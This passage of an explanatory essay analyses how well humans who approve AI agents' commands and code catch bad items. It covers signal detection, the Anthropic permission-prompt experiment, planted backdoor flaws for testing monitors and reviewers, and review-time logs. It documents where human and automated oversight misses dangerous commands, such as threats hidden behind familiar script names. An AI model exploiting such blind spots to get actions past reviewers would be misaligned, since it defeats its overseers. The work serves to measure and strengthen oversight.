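In the simplest version, each item gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, which we can treat as a number. Good items average 0 and bad items average d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), with the same bell-shaped spread around each average and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects anything above a threshold t. The false-rejection rate f is the share of good items above t, and the catch rate c is the share of bad items above it:

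f = 1 − Φ(t) and c = 1 − Φ(t − d′),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A large d′ means that the reviewer can easily tell the two kinds of item apart. Someone who doesn't look at all has a d′ of zero. (Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing here because epidemiologists use that word for c.)

Suppose a reviewer starts with d′ = 2 and t = 1. The catch rate can fall to 50% in either of two ways:

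| | f | c | An approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by | A rejection multiplies the odds that an item is bad by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (d′ = 2, t = 1) | 15.9% | 84.1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Higher threshold (d′ = 2, t = 2) | 2.3% | 50% | 2.0 | 22 |
| Poorer discrimination (d′ = 1, t = 1) | 15.9% | 50% | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Approvals lose most of their value whether the reviewer's threshold for rejecting work has risen or the reviewer has got worse at telling good work from bad. Rejections become much stronger evidence in the first case and weaker evidence in the second, so anyone using an experienced reviewer's rejections as labels for bad work needs to know which change has happened. If both error rates are known, the reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad can be measured as d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z is the inverse of Φ.

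When targets are rare in visual search, what changes is mostly people's threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while discrimination differed by 0.13, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The 1.8 is probably too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

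Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms in that sitting, 27% compared with 20%, though this difference could be due to chance.

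On the simple model, those figures imply that d′ was about 1.8 in the sitting and 1.4 in the clinic, so discrimination may also have been worse in the clinic. With only 50 cancers, the gap could easily be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that the sitting was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists would, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

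People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes findings that as targets become rarer, searchers look at fewer objects per image and answer "nothing there" faster. In a long pull request, stopping early would probably show up as poorer discrimination between good and bad code, because reviewers can't suspect a problem in lines they haven't read.

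These experiments used images, so it isn't clear how strong the effect is for code or permission prompts. Feedback seems to strengthen it, since Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Code reviewers rarely find that out quickly, which suggests a weaker effect for them. But a user who approves a command and sees the work continue normally gets a kind of feedback too, nearly always that approving was fine.

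### When it makes sense to stop looking

Raising the threshold when faults are rare isn't necessarily a mistake. Evans and colleagues call the response "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, and the model shows why. If a missed fault and a false rejection cost the same, the best policy is to reject an item when it is more likely bad than good. An item with suspicion x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from the bad group as from the good group, before taking account of how common each group is. Multiplying by the starting odds, b/(1 − b), and finding where the result equals 1 gives the best threshold:

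t = d′/2 + ln((1 − b)/b)/d′.

With d′ = 2 and half of all items bad, the threshold t is 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of bad items. If only 5% are bad, t rises to about 2.5 and the catch rate falls to about 32%. The reviewer can still tell good from bad equally well and makes the fewest possible errors overall, but misses about two-thirds of the bad items. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false rejection, the best threshold returns to 1. In cancer screening, a missed tumour does far more harm than a second scan, but radiologists still seem to raise their thresholds when tumours are rare.

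The formula assumes that checking takes no time or effort. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied people monitoring machines, argued more broadly in 2000 that even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some faults, so a miss doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a study has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required. None of the field studies above can show this, because none measured both how often the agents were wrong and how much harm the errors caused.

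Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's items are bad, that each bad item causes a loss of $200 if somebody approves it, and that a careful review catches 90% of them. A review then prevents an average loss of

0.005 × 0.9 × $200 = $0.90.

If a review takes one minute of a developer who costs $60 an hour, it costs $1. The review was worth $9 when 5% of the agent's items were bad, but it isn't worth doing once that rate falls below the break-even point of about 0.56%. A developer who checks everything above that rate and nothing below it is behaving sensibly in both cases.

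Unclear prompts give reviewers less reason to check. If a review catches only 13.6% of bad items, as in Anthropic's experiment, it is worth about 14 cents in this example, and a $1 review would be worth its cost only if more than 3.7% of items were bad.

The argument doesn't justify approving everything, because the average hides large differences between requests. If a few requests could each destroy $20,000 worth of data and are bad as often as the rest, reviewing one of them is worth $90. A sensible reviewer reads the dangerous requests and clicks through the rest, which is roughly what most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues say they do. A review is also worth less to the reviewer if somebody else bears the loss. A review worth 90 cents to the company is worth only 9 cents to a developer who would suffer a tenth of the damage.

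A harder problem is that the reviewer has to know the bad-item rate. Someone who stops checking learns about faults only when they cause visible trouble. If an update to the agent later raised the rate from 0.5% to 5%, each review would be worth $9 again and not checking would become a mistake, but the reviewer might take a long time to find out.

### What happens to the record

A reviewer can be right to stop looking, and the record still becomes useless to anyone who wants to learn from it. Take 10,000 items at the rates in the example, and assume that reviewers never reject a good one:

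| | Reviewer checks every item | Reviewer checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing | $10,000 | $0 |
| Loss from bad items approved | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Rejections on record | 45 | 0 |
| Bad items among those approved | 5 of 9,955 | 50 of 10,000 |
| An approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by | 10 | 1 |

Approving every item without looking saves $1,000, but the approvals, which were fairly good evidence when the reviewer looked, no longer provide any. The approved items are still 99.5% good only because 99.5% of the agent's items were good to begin with. The approvals don't show which 50 are bad, so a developer who trained on them would reward all 50.

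The worse record has the higher approval rate, 100% compared with 99.55%. A manager who used the two records to decide how much freedom to give each agent would give more to the one whose work nobody had read.

The careful reviewer's extra $1,000 buys 45 labelled faults, at about $22 each. A company that trains a model on the record might gladly pay that. But the reviewer bears the cost and somebody else gets most of the benefit, which economists call an externality, so there is no reason to expect reviewers to provide these labels on their own. A company therefore can't rely on its reviewers' good sense to keep the record informative.

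The same problem affects tools that learn a user's permissions from past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and shouldn't by itself count as a wish for the agent to repeat the action in future. Users may well have given most of the approvals such a tool learns from after they stopped reading the requests, since unread approvals are the quickest to give.

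## Planting known errors to measure how many reviewers catch

The most direct way to measure reviewers' catch rate is to plant known errors among the real items and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject k of n planted errors, the estimated catch rate is k/n. The catch rate can't be calculated from a log alone, because a log doesn't show which of the approved items were bad.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

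Anthropic used this method in the experiment behind the 13.6% figure. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

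Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (about 14%) refused the command. With a sample this large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points in either direction.

Anthropic also put the same commands through Claude Code's automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

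| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check and the testers together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a human reviewer raised the share by about 0.6 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the testers were worst at catching the commands that the check missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that it blocked but only 5.2% of those that it allowed. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the check's 116 misses instead of 6. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, assuming the sessions were independent. Some of the commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

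The catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If the timing was random, the drop is good evidence that attention faded. But if the testers who saw the command late were those who got through prompts quickly, some of the drop could be due to differences between the testers.

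The 13.6% figure also has limitations. Anthropic had a product to justify, since it published the comparison when announcing that the check would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, which would make them less careful. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which would make them more careful, and it isn't clear which effect was larger. The experiment used only clearly dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about how often reviewers catch subtle faults.

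The most important gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe prompts that looked similar to the dangerous ones. Without that rate, we can't tell how well they could distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. Their d′ (a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory) would be about 1.2 if they rejected 1% of those safe prompts, but about 0.2 if they rejected 10%, which would mean they could barely tell the two apart.

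The catch rate was very different in a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, where players approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players caught about two-thirds of the threats and 88% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a machine.

Unlike ordinary work, the game used volunteers, warned them about threats, and showed them commands of which about 34% were threats. But the gap between 88% and 13.6% suggests that many of Anthropic's testers would have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. Not looking probably explains more of their low catch rate than an inability to recognise the danger.

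A catch rate also isn't enough by itself, because someone who refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with no safe items. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which usually deletes old build files, 45% of the time.

### Airports, laboratories and annotation

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for about 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a system that the US aviation regulator was about to introduce. The system displays fictional guns and other threats in the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. This technique is called threat image projection.

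The best evidence on how well it works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to put a threat into 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button and learned immediately whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without the projected threat.

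Buser and colleagues compared these scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on projections. The scores were therefore useful for ranking screeners or tracking changes over time, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would catch.

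Like Anthropic's experiment, the airport data don't provide a false-alarm rate. The researchers couldn't calculate one because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those broke a rule about liquids or electronics.

Such a programme is also hard to run. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no projection results in one year. Officials said this was partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, which left projection switched off for an extended period.

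Clinical laboratories in the US must take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose correct results are known only to the organisers. These tests are an imperfect precedent for planting known errors, because laboratories usually know which samples are the tests. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a paper on veterinary laboratories, notes that a laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although it would analyse a real sample once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work to concentrate on the test.

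*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston sends made-up cases through its normal workflow in sections such as toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts don't know which cases are made up. The laboratory still runs the announced tests that its accreditation requires, but the blind cases also test the rest of the workflow around the analysis.

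Companies that pay people to label data have long used a similar method, mixing in "gold questions" whose answers they already know. A worker who gets too many wrong may lose access to the task, and the company may discard that worker's other labels. Unlike airport projections, gold questions normally have correct answers that cover every possible label, so they measure wrongful rejections as well as missed errors. But the supply of gold questions is limited, and workers who see the same ones often enough, or discuss them with each other, can learn to recognise them and be careful only on those.

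### A proposal to test reviewers at AI companies

Inside the companies that build AI agents, automated monitors read most of what the agents do and pass a few cases to human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes testing these checks by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work. The companies would then report the share of these flaws that got past both the monitors and the reviewers.

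A second measure would cover major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. Companies would plant flawed proposals and report how many the decision-makers overrode.

Apollo has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues write that no company has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind the monitors. They quote Anthropic as saying it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers isn't a comparable test, because the testers stood in for ordinary users.

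The first measure would be useful, but a company couldn't learn much about its human reviewers from it. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering, so nearly every planted flaw that goes uncaught will be one that no person saw. To measure the reviewers' catch rate, a company would also have to put flaws directly among those 50. At a rate of 4%, that is two a week, or about 100 a year, which would be enough to roughly estimate the catch rate of the whole team but not of each member.

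The second measure has even fewer cases to draw on, because a company may make only a handful of release decisions in a year. Planting a flawed proposal among them would also take a lot of senior people's time.

### Designing a test

A company should start by planting the faults its reviewers are supposed to stop. For permission prompts, these might include deleting files outside the project, sending passwords to an outside server, and running a script the agent has just altered. For pull requests, they might include a disabled test or a calculation that ignores refunds. Each planted error needs a severity rating, because reviewers could miss every leaked password and still have a respectable average catch rate if they caught all the cosmetic faults.

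The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) argues that a test must be able to separate the best performers from the worst, and that this requires a range of difficulty. The US airport agency adjusts its images for the same reason. According to GAO, it may replace an image that nearly everyone spots, and it checks whether one that people often miss is unrealistically hard.

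People disagree about what counts as an error, so two competent people should examine each planted error with all the relevant information, and the company should use it only if both would reject it. The company should then show it to reviewers in the form they would normally see. If the normal prompt hides the contents of a script, the planted one should too, since the aim is to measure what reviewers catch in practice.

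The most realistic errors to plant are probably ones that agents have made and someone later found. A made-up command unrelated to the current task is likely to stand out. Before the Houston laboratory introduced its blind tests, it studied how each section received evidence so that the made-up cases would look like ordinary ones.

Planted errors must also be harmless. For a permission prompt, it's enough to change the displayed text, as in Anthropic's experiment, and run nothing if the user approves. A pull request needs more care because other people and programs may act on it after the merge. The company's system can block a planted change when the reviewer approves it, then tell the reviewer what it was. The company also needs a confidential list of planted items so it can clean up afterwards and keep them out of training data and the agent's own record.

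Airports typically plant test threats in 1% to 4% of bags. The right rate depends partly on how common real faults are. If 0.5% of an agent's items are bad and a company plants errors in another 3%, reviewers will see about seven times as many bad items as before. A lower rate disturbs the work less but takes longer to produce a result.

Each type of planted error should have matching good items. For example, a command that deletes the source code could be matched with one that deletes old build files, and a request to send data to an unknown server could be matched with one to send it to the company's own server. The share of these good items that reviewers reject is a false-rejection rate for items that look suspicious, and it will usually be higher than the rate for all good items.

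Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not when an error will appear or what it will look like. The screeners at the European airport knew about the projections. The programme would be hard to keep secret, and reviewers who discovered it by accident might reasonably feel tricked. Reviewers should also know what will happen if they miss an error. If they are punished for misses, their safest strategy is to reject anything that looks odd, which would show up as rejections of the matching good items.

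Telling reviewers the result straight away teaches them what they missed and keeps them from wasting an hour investigating a fake fault. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no projection. A code reviewer who rejects a suspicious change and then learns that it wasn't a test could likewise assume the change is safe. One remedy is to run occasional tests that the system doesn't reveal, as airports do with real items.

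### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 2 of 10 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%. This uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when samples are small. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

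An interval this wide matters in practice. If a reviewer has approved 300 items in a row, a catch rate of 51% would mean the bad-item rate is below about 2%, while a catch rate of 6% would only mean it is below about 17%. Even a reviewer who catches 10 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate as low as 72%, because the test is so small.

The interval narrows slowly as the number of planted errors grows:

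| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

A user who answers 50 prompts a day, 2% of them planted, sees one planted error a day, so reaching 100 takes about 20 working weeks. A team of 20 such users reaches 100 in one week. Most companies will have to pool results across a team, or across everyone who does the same kind of review. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommended pooling data before judging airport screeners.

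Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. A company needs about 100 planted errors at each stage of the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the drop in Anthropic's experiment. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more.

In the airport study, Buser and colleagues measured how many projected threats it takes to tell individual screeners apart reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, which they consider adequate for a first indication, took about 100 projections per screener. If a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 on average. The number of projections needed rose over the four years as screeners caught more of them and their scores clustered near the top.

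They also found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability changes with the length of the test. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Cutting a 100-item test with a reliability of 0.7 to 10 items would lower its reliability to about 0.19.

To estimate how many errors a reviewer catches, a company can average the reviewer's own score with the team's, weighting the reviewer's score by the reliability and the team's by one minus the reliability. If the team catches 50% of planted errors and one member catches 2 of 10, a reliability of 0.19 gives that member an estimate of 0.19 × 20% + 0.81 × 50%, or about 44%. The company should probably test this reviewer more before drawing any conclusion. The 0.19 comes from airport screeners, and if code reviewers differ from each other more than screeners do,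 a short test will be more informative about each of them.

### Whether the result carries over to real work

People who suspect they are being tested behave differently. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper on forensic examiners, notes that announced tests may inflate accuracy for this reason. The US airport security agency found evidence of the same problem when a contractor repeated its covert tests at 40 airports. GAO reports that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on the local ones, and that officials suspected the local tests hadn't stayed secret.

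The agency's later precautions, which GAO described in 2019, would also suit a software company. Inspectors notified the airport's security director only just before they started, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because they had no reliable way to stop word from spreading. They discarded results from officers who had seen the same test item before, following rules they had to write down before testing began. A company could ask reviewers after each planted error whether they had suspected a test, and report the catch rate with and without those who had. If the two rates differ much, it is safer to rely on the lower one.

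Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. Because of the prevalence effect, adding faults should make reviewers catch a larger share of them, which is one reason airports project threat images. But the measured rate then applies only while the planting continues. A company that gets a good result after a month and stops planting has no reason to expect the same rate afterwards.

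A company could estimate the size of this effect by randomly assigning half its reviewers a planting rate of 1% and the other half 4%. If both groups catch about the same share of errors, the planted errors probably aren't affecting vigilance much. If the 4% group catches a larger share, reviewers who see no planted errors probably catch a smaller share than the 1% group. Anthropic's design largely avoids this problem because each tester saw only one dangerous command and had already decided on it before it could affect their expectations.

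Planted errors may also fail to resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate projected images for signs of artificiality. Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic, and think this may be why screeners did better on projections than on real items. Familiarity with the images could also have raised screeners' scores, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year.

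The mix of errors matters at least as much as how realistic each one is. In the browser game, players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands but only about 48% of threats hidden behind a familiar script name, such as `npm run analyze`. If four-fifths of an agent's real errors were hidden and the rest were obvious, players would catch about 56% of them, but a test with only obvious errors would give a rate of 88%. Nobody knows the real mix for sure, because the errors that reviewers miss are the least likely to come to light. It's therefore better to report a catch rate for each type of error, and to use the lowest rate when making a decision that depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

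None of these corrections can recover the catch rate for approvals from before the programme began. Reviewers may have been less careful then because they didn't expect tests, or more careful because they hadn't yet got used to the prompts. For those approvals, a company has to rely on its logs from the time.

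## Judging care from review time and other logged behaviour

Logs can record how long reviewers took, which files they opened and whether they ran anything. This evidence exposes careless reviews more reliably than it confirms careful ones, because a review can be too short for the reviewer to have read the work, but a long review time doesn't show that they read it.

### What logs can show

| Logged behaviour | What it suggests | What it misses |
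|---|---|---|
| Active review time | The person had time to read | Reading done in another window; staring without reading |
| Scrolling | The whole item passed across the screen | Whether the person took any of it in |
| Files opened | The person looked past the summary | Files they already knew; files they opened and ignored |
| Tests run | The person looked for failures | Faults that the tests don't cover |
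| Comments | The person read at least one part | Careful readers who found nothing to say |
| Edits | The person understood one part well enough to change it | Faults elsewhere in the item |
| A long streak of approvals | The person may have stopped judging | The possibility that every item was good |

Comments and edits are the strongest signs of care, because they are hard to produce without reading at least some of the work. Their absence is much weaker evidence of carelessness, since good work gives a reviewer little to comment on or change.

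*Habituation at the Gate*, the study of 400 people reviewing agents' pull requests, recommends "streak audits", in which a second person inspects long runs of approvals. If the trigger is set as low as 50 approvals in a row, it will often flag careful reviewers. Someone who judges each item on its merits and approves 97% of them has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 (0.97⁵⁰).

In the same study, the median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The researchers measured from when the agent opened the pull request to when the reviewer submitted a verdict, so nearly all of the interval is probably time in the queue, and the increase doesn't show that reviewers became more thorough. The median grew by 576 minutes, which would hide a drop in reading time from twenty minutes to ten.

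The researchers suggest that backlogs grew or that people gave routine agent work a low priority. They also infer from the fall in comments that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting code, but they didn't measure that time.

To measure active review time, a tool has to record when the reviewer opens the item, count only the time it is in the front window, and stop the clock after a set period without a scroll or key press. The last rule can undercount careful review, because a one-minute cutoff would stop the clock while a reviewer was still thinking about a difficult function.

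For a permission prompt, it's simpler to record the time between the prompt appearing and the person answering. Unless they had already seen the command elsewhere, they can't have spent longer than this reading it. A short delay can therefore rule out a careful review, but a long one could mean either that the person read carefully or that they stepped away.

### Times too short for any reading

Cigna, a large US health insurer, provides an extreme case. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system used an algorithm to flag claims where the treatment wasn't on a list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Each signature counts as approval of the algorithm's output, even though it rejected a patient's claim, because it let the algorithm's decision stand.

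ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a doctor could read about five words in that time. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 cases in ten seconds.

Some reviews could have been long, but at least 98% of the claims, or 294,000 of the 300,000, got less than a minute, however the doctors divided their time. If 2% had received a full minute each, they alone would have accounted for the whole average of 1.2 seconds (0.02 × 60). The same calculation works on any log that contains only an average.

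If the times are right, hardly any of these signatures followed a careful review, and the doctors must have caught almost none of the algorithm's errors. The denials were therefore about as accurate as the algorithm, which could have been very accurate or very poor, and the signatures don't help us tell which. An outside reviewer did overturn the denial that ProPublica describes in most detail, but that was one case, chosen for a news story, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

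Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the company had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

Patients sued. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed six named plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let part of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), and the parties had agreed to coordinate depositions with a second class action over PxDx.

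Review time rarely shows clearly whether an approval was careful. A developer can properly review `git status` in one second, so a fixed minimum of a second or two would count some good reviews as careless.

### How educational testers detect rapid guessing

Educational testers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Someone taking a computer-based test that doesn't affect their grades may click through questions without reading them, in which case testers can't judge what the person knows from a wrong answer. Testers call answering this way "rapid guessing", as opposed to "solution behaviour", where the person tries to work out the answer.

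The simplest method is to set a time threshold for each question and treat any faster answer as a guess. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong based their thresholds on question length. They used three seconds for questions under 200 characters, ten for those over 1,000, and five for anything in between. Answers faster than these thresholds were right about as often as blind guesses would be, which is good evidence that the thresholds were roughly right.

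The idea of a threshold for each item also applies to approvals, but with different numbers. Three seconds is too strict for `git status`, and ten seconds is far too lenient for a 400-line pull request. A company could start from reading speeds measured on code. In an eye-tracking experiment at two Swedish universities, reviewers spent roughly 25 seconds looking at one 25-line piece of code, or a second a line. At that speed, 400 lines take nearly seven minutes. Some people read faster, so a sensible threshold would be well below that, but still above 40 seconds.

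A time threshold is harder to check for approvals than for test answers, because testers have an answer key and can see at what speed answers become no better than chance. Approval logs don't show which approvals were correct, but reviewers can be given work with planted errors. The threshold should then be set at the review time where they begin to catch those errors.

Deborah Schnipke and David Scrams took a different approach in 1997, with a test whose time limit left some people hurrying through the last questions. Instead of choosing a cutoff, they modelled the response times to a question as a mixture of two overlapping distributions, one for rapid guesses and one for real attempts. If a share π of the answers are rapid, and g₁(t) and g₂(t) are the heights of the fast and slow curves at time t, the chance that an answer given after time t was a rapid guess is

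πg₁(t) / (πg₁(t) + (1 − π)g₂(t)).

To apply this to approvals, suppose 60% of those in a log come from a fast group with a median review time of 1.5 seconds and 40% from a slow group with a median of 12 seconds. (Review times in each group follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations of 0.5 for the fast group and 0.6 for the slow one.) An approval after 2 seconds has a 99% chance of being from the fast group. The chance falls to 58% after 4 seconds and 7% after 6 seconds. Using these probabilities is better than using a cutoff at 4 seconds, which would treat approvals at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds as completely different.

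The main difficulty is that permission prompts vary, whereas thousands of people answer the same test question. If a log mixes short commands with long ones, approvals may fall into a fast group and a slow group even if everyone read every prompt in full. Analysts should therefore fit the curves separately to similar prompts, such as all requests to install a package. Even then, the method only separates fast approvals from slow ones and can't show that the fast ones were careless.

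Wise and Kong also used their thresholds to give each person a response-time effort score, which is the share of questions on which the person took longer than the threshold. A common rule in testing is to exclude anyone who scores below 0.9. A reviewer who spent longer than the threshold on 90 of 300 approvals would score 0.3. The 0.9 rule would probably exclude most users of permission prompts, so the score is more useful for comparing teams, hours of the day or kinds of request. It also overstates effort, because someone who daydreams for twenty seconds and then clicks counts as making an effort.

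The effort-moderated model, which Wise and Christine DeMars published in 2006, goes a step further and uses the classification when estimating ability. Let S be 1 if the person took longer than the threshold and 0 if not, and let k be the number of answer options. Then

chance of a right answer = S × (chance given the person's ability) + (1 − S) × 1/k.

For a rapid guess, the first term is zero, so the answer doesn't affect the estimate of ability. Wise and DeMars found that this model fitted data containing rapid guesses better than a standard model did.

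The version for approvals needs one change. A person guessing on a test picks more or less at random, but a person clearing prompts nearly always picks "approve". The guessing term for catching a bad item is therefore about zero instead of 1/k:

chance of rejecting a bad item = S × (catch rate of a slower review).

Estimates of quality then exclude rapid approvals. If a user approves 300 items in a row, 210 of them rapidly, and slower reviews catch half of all bad items, the upper bound on the bad-item rate is 3/(0.5 × 90), or about 6.7%. Counting all 300 approvals would give a bound of 2%.

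### Fast choices as strong preferences

Psychologists and economists often interpret a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference rather than carelessness. Someone who much prefers apples to oranges chooses between them quickly, while someone who hardly cares takes longer. If that holds for the people who rate AI outputs, a developer who discards fast answers is discarding the clearest ones.

The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence at time τ is

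E(τ) = μτ + B(τ),

where B is random noise and μ, the drift, is how much more the person values the first option than the second. They choose the first option if the evidence reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. The distance a measures caution, meaning how much evidence the person requires. Starting from zero, the model gives

chance of choosing the first option = 1/(1 + e^(−2aμ)) and average time = a × tanh(aμ)/μ,

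where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. (A real response also includes a delay for taking in the question.) A larger difference in value makes the choice both more predictable and faster.

Times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a = 1, a person whose drift is 2 chooses the first option 98.2% of the time, and one whose drift is 3 does so 99.8% of the time. Telling the two apart from choices alone would take hundreds of observations. But their average times are 0.48 and 0.33 units, a difference of nearly a third. If we score the choices as +1 and −1, the two formulas combine into a very simple one for a = 1:

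μ = average choice / average time.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, built a training loss on this formula. (A loss is the quantity that training pushes down.) The obvious version is (Y − rt)², where Y is the choice, r is the model's estimate of the difference in value and t is a prediction of the average time for that comparison. It's fragile, because if t is 10% too high, r comes out 9% too low. Their version adds a correction that uses the observed time T and a rough first estimate r₀:

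(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)².

If t and r₀ are both 10% too high, the new estimate is wrong by less than 1%, because the remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. The paper also proves that the error grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences in ordinary choice-only training, but far more slowly with the new method.

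They tested the loss on simple linear rewards, on small neural networks and on Pick-a-Pic, a set of about 500,000 examples of AI-generated images. It beat both the obvious version and choice-only training each time. But a drift-diffusion simulation produced all the choices and times, even for the images. The results therefore show that the method works if people behave like the model, which the tests did not check.

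Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume much less in *ResponseRank*. Their method only compares an annotator's times with other times from the same annotator, so it doesn't matter that some people are slower than others. If one person took 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds over three comparisons, training pushes the model to treat the first preference as the strongest and the third as the weakest. Each ranking ends with an artificial entry fixed at zero, which also pushes the model to get the direction of every preference right.

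With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched standard training while using 61% to 83% of the data. But real response times were not a useful signal of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked much better, raising the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the recorded times were too long because the workers also had to explain and categorise their choices. Some workers may also have been rushing, which would rank their least considered answers as the strongest preferences.

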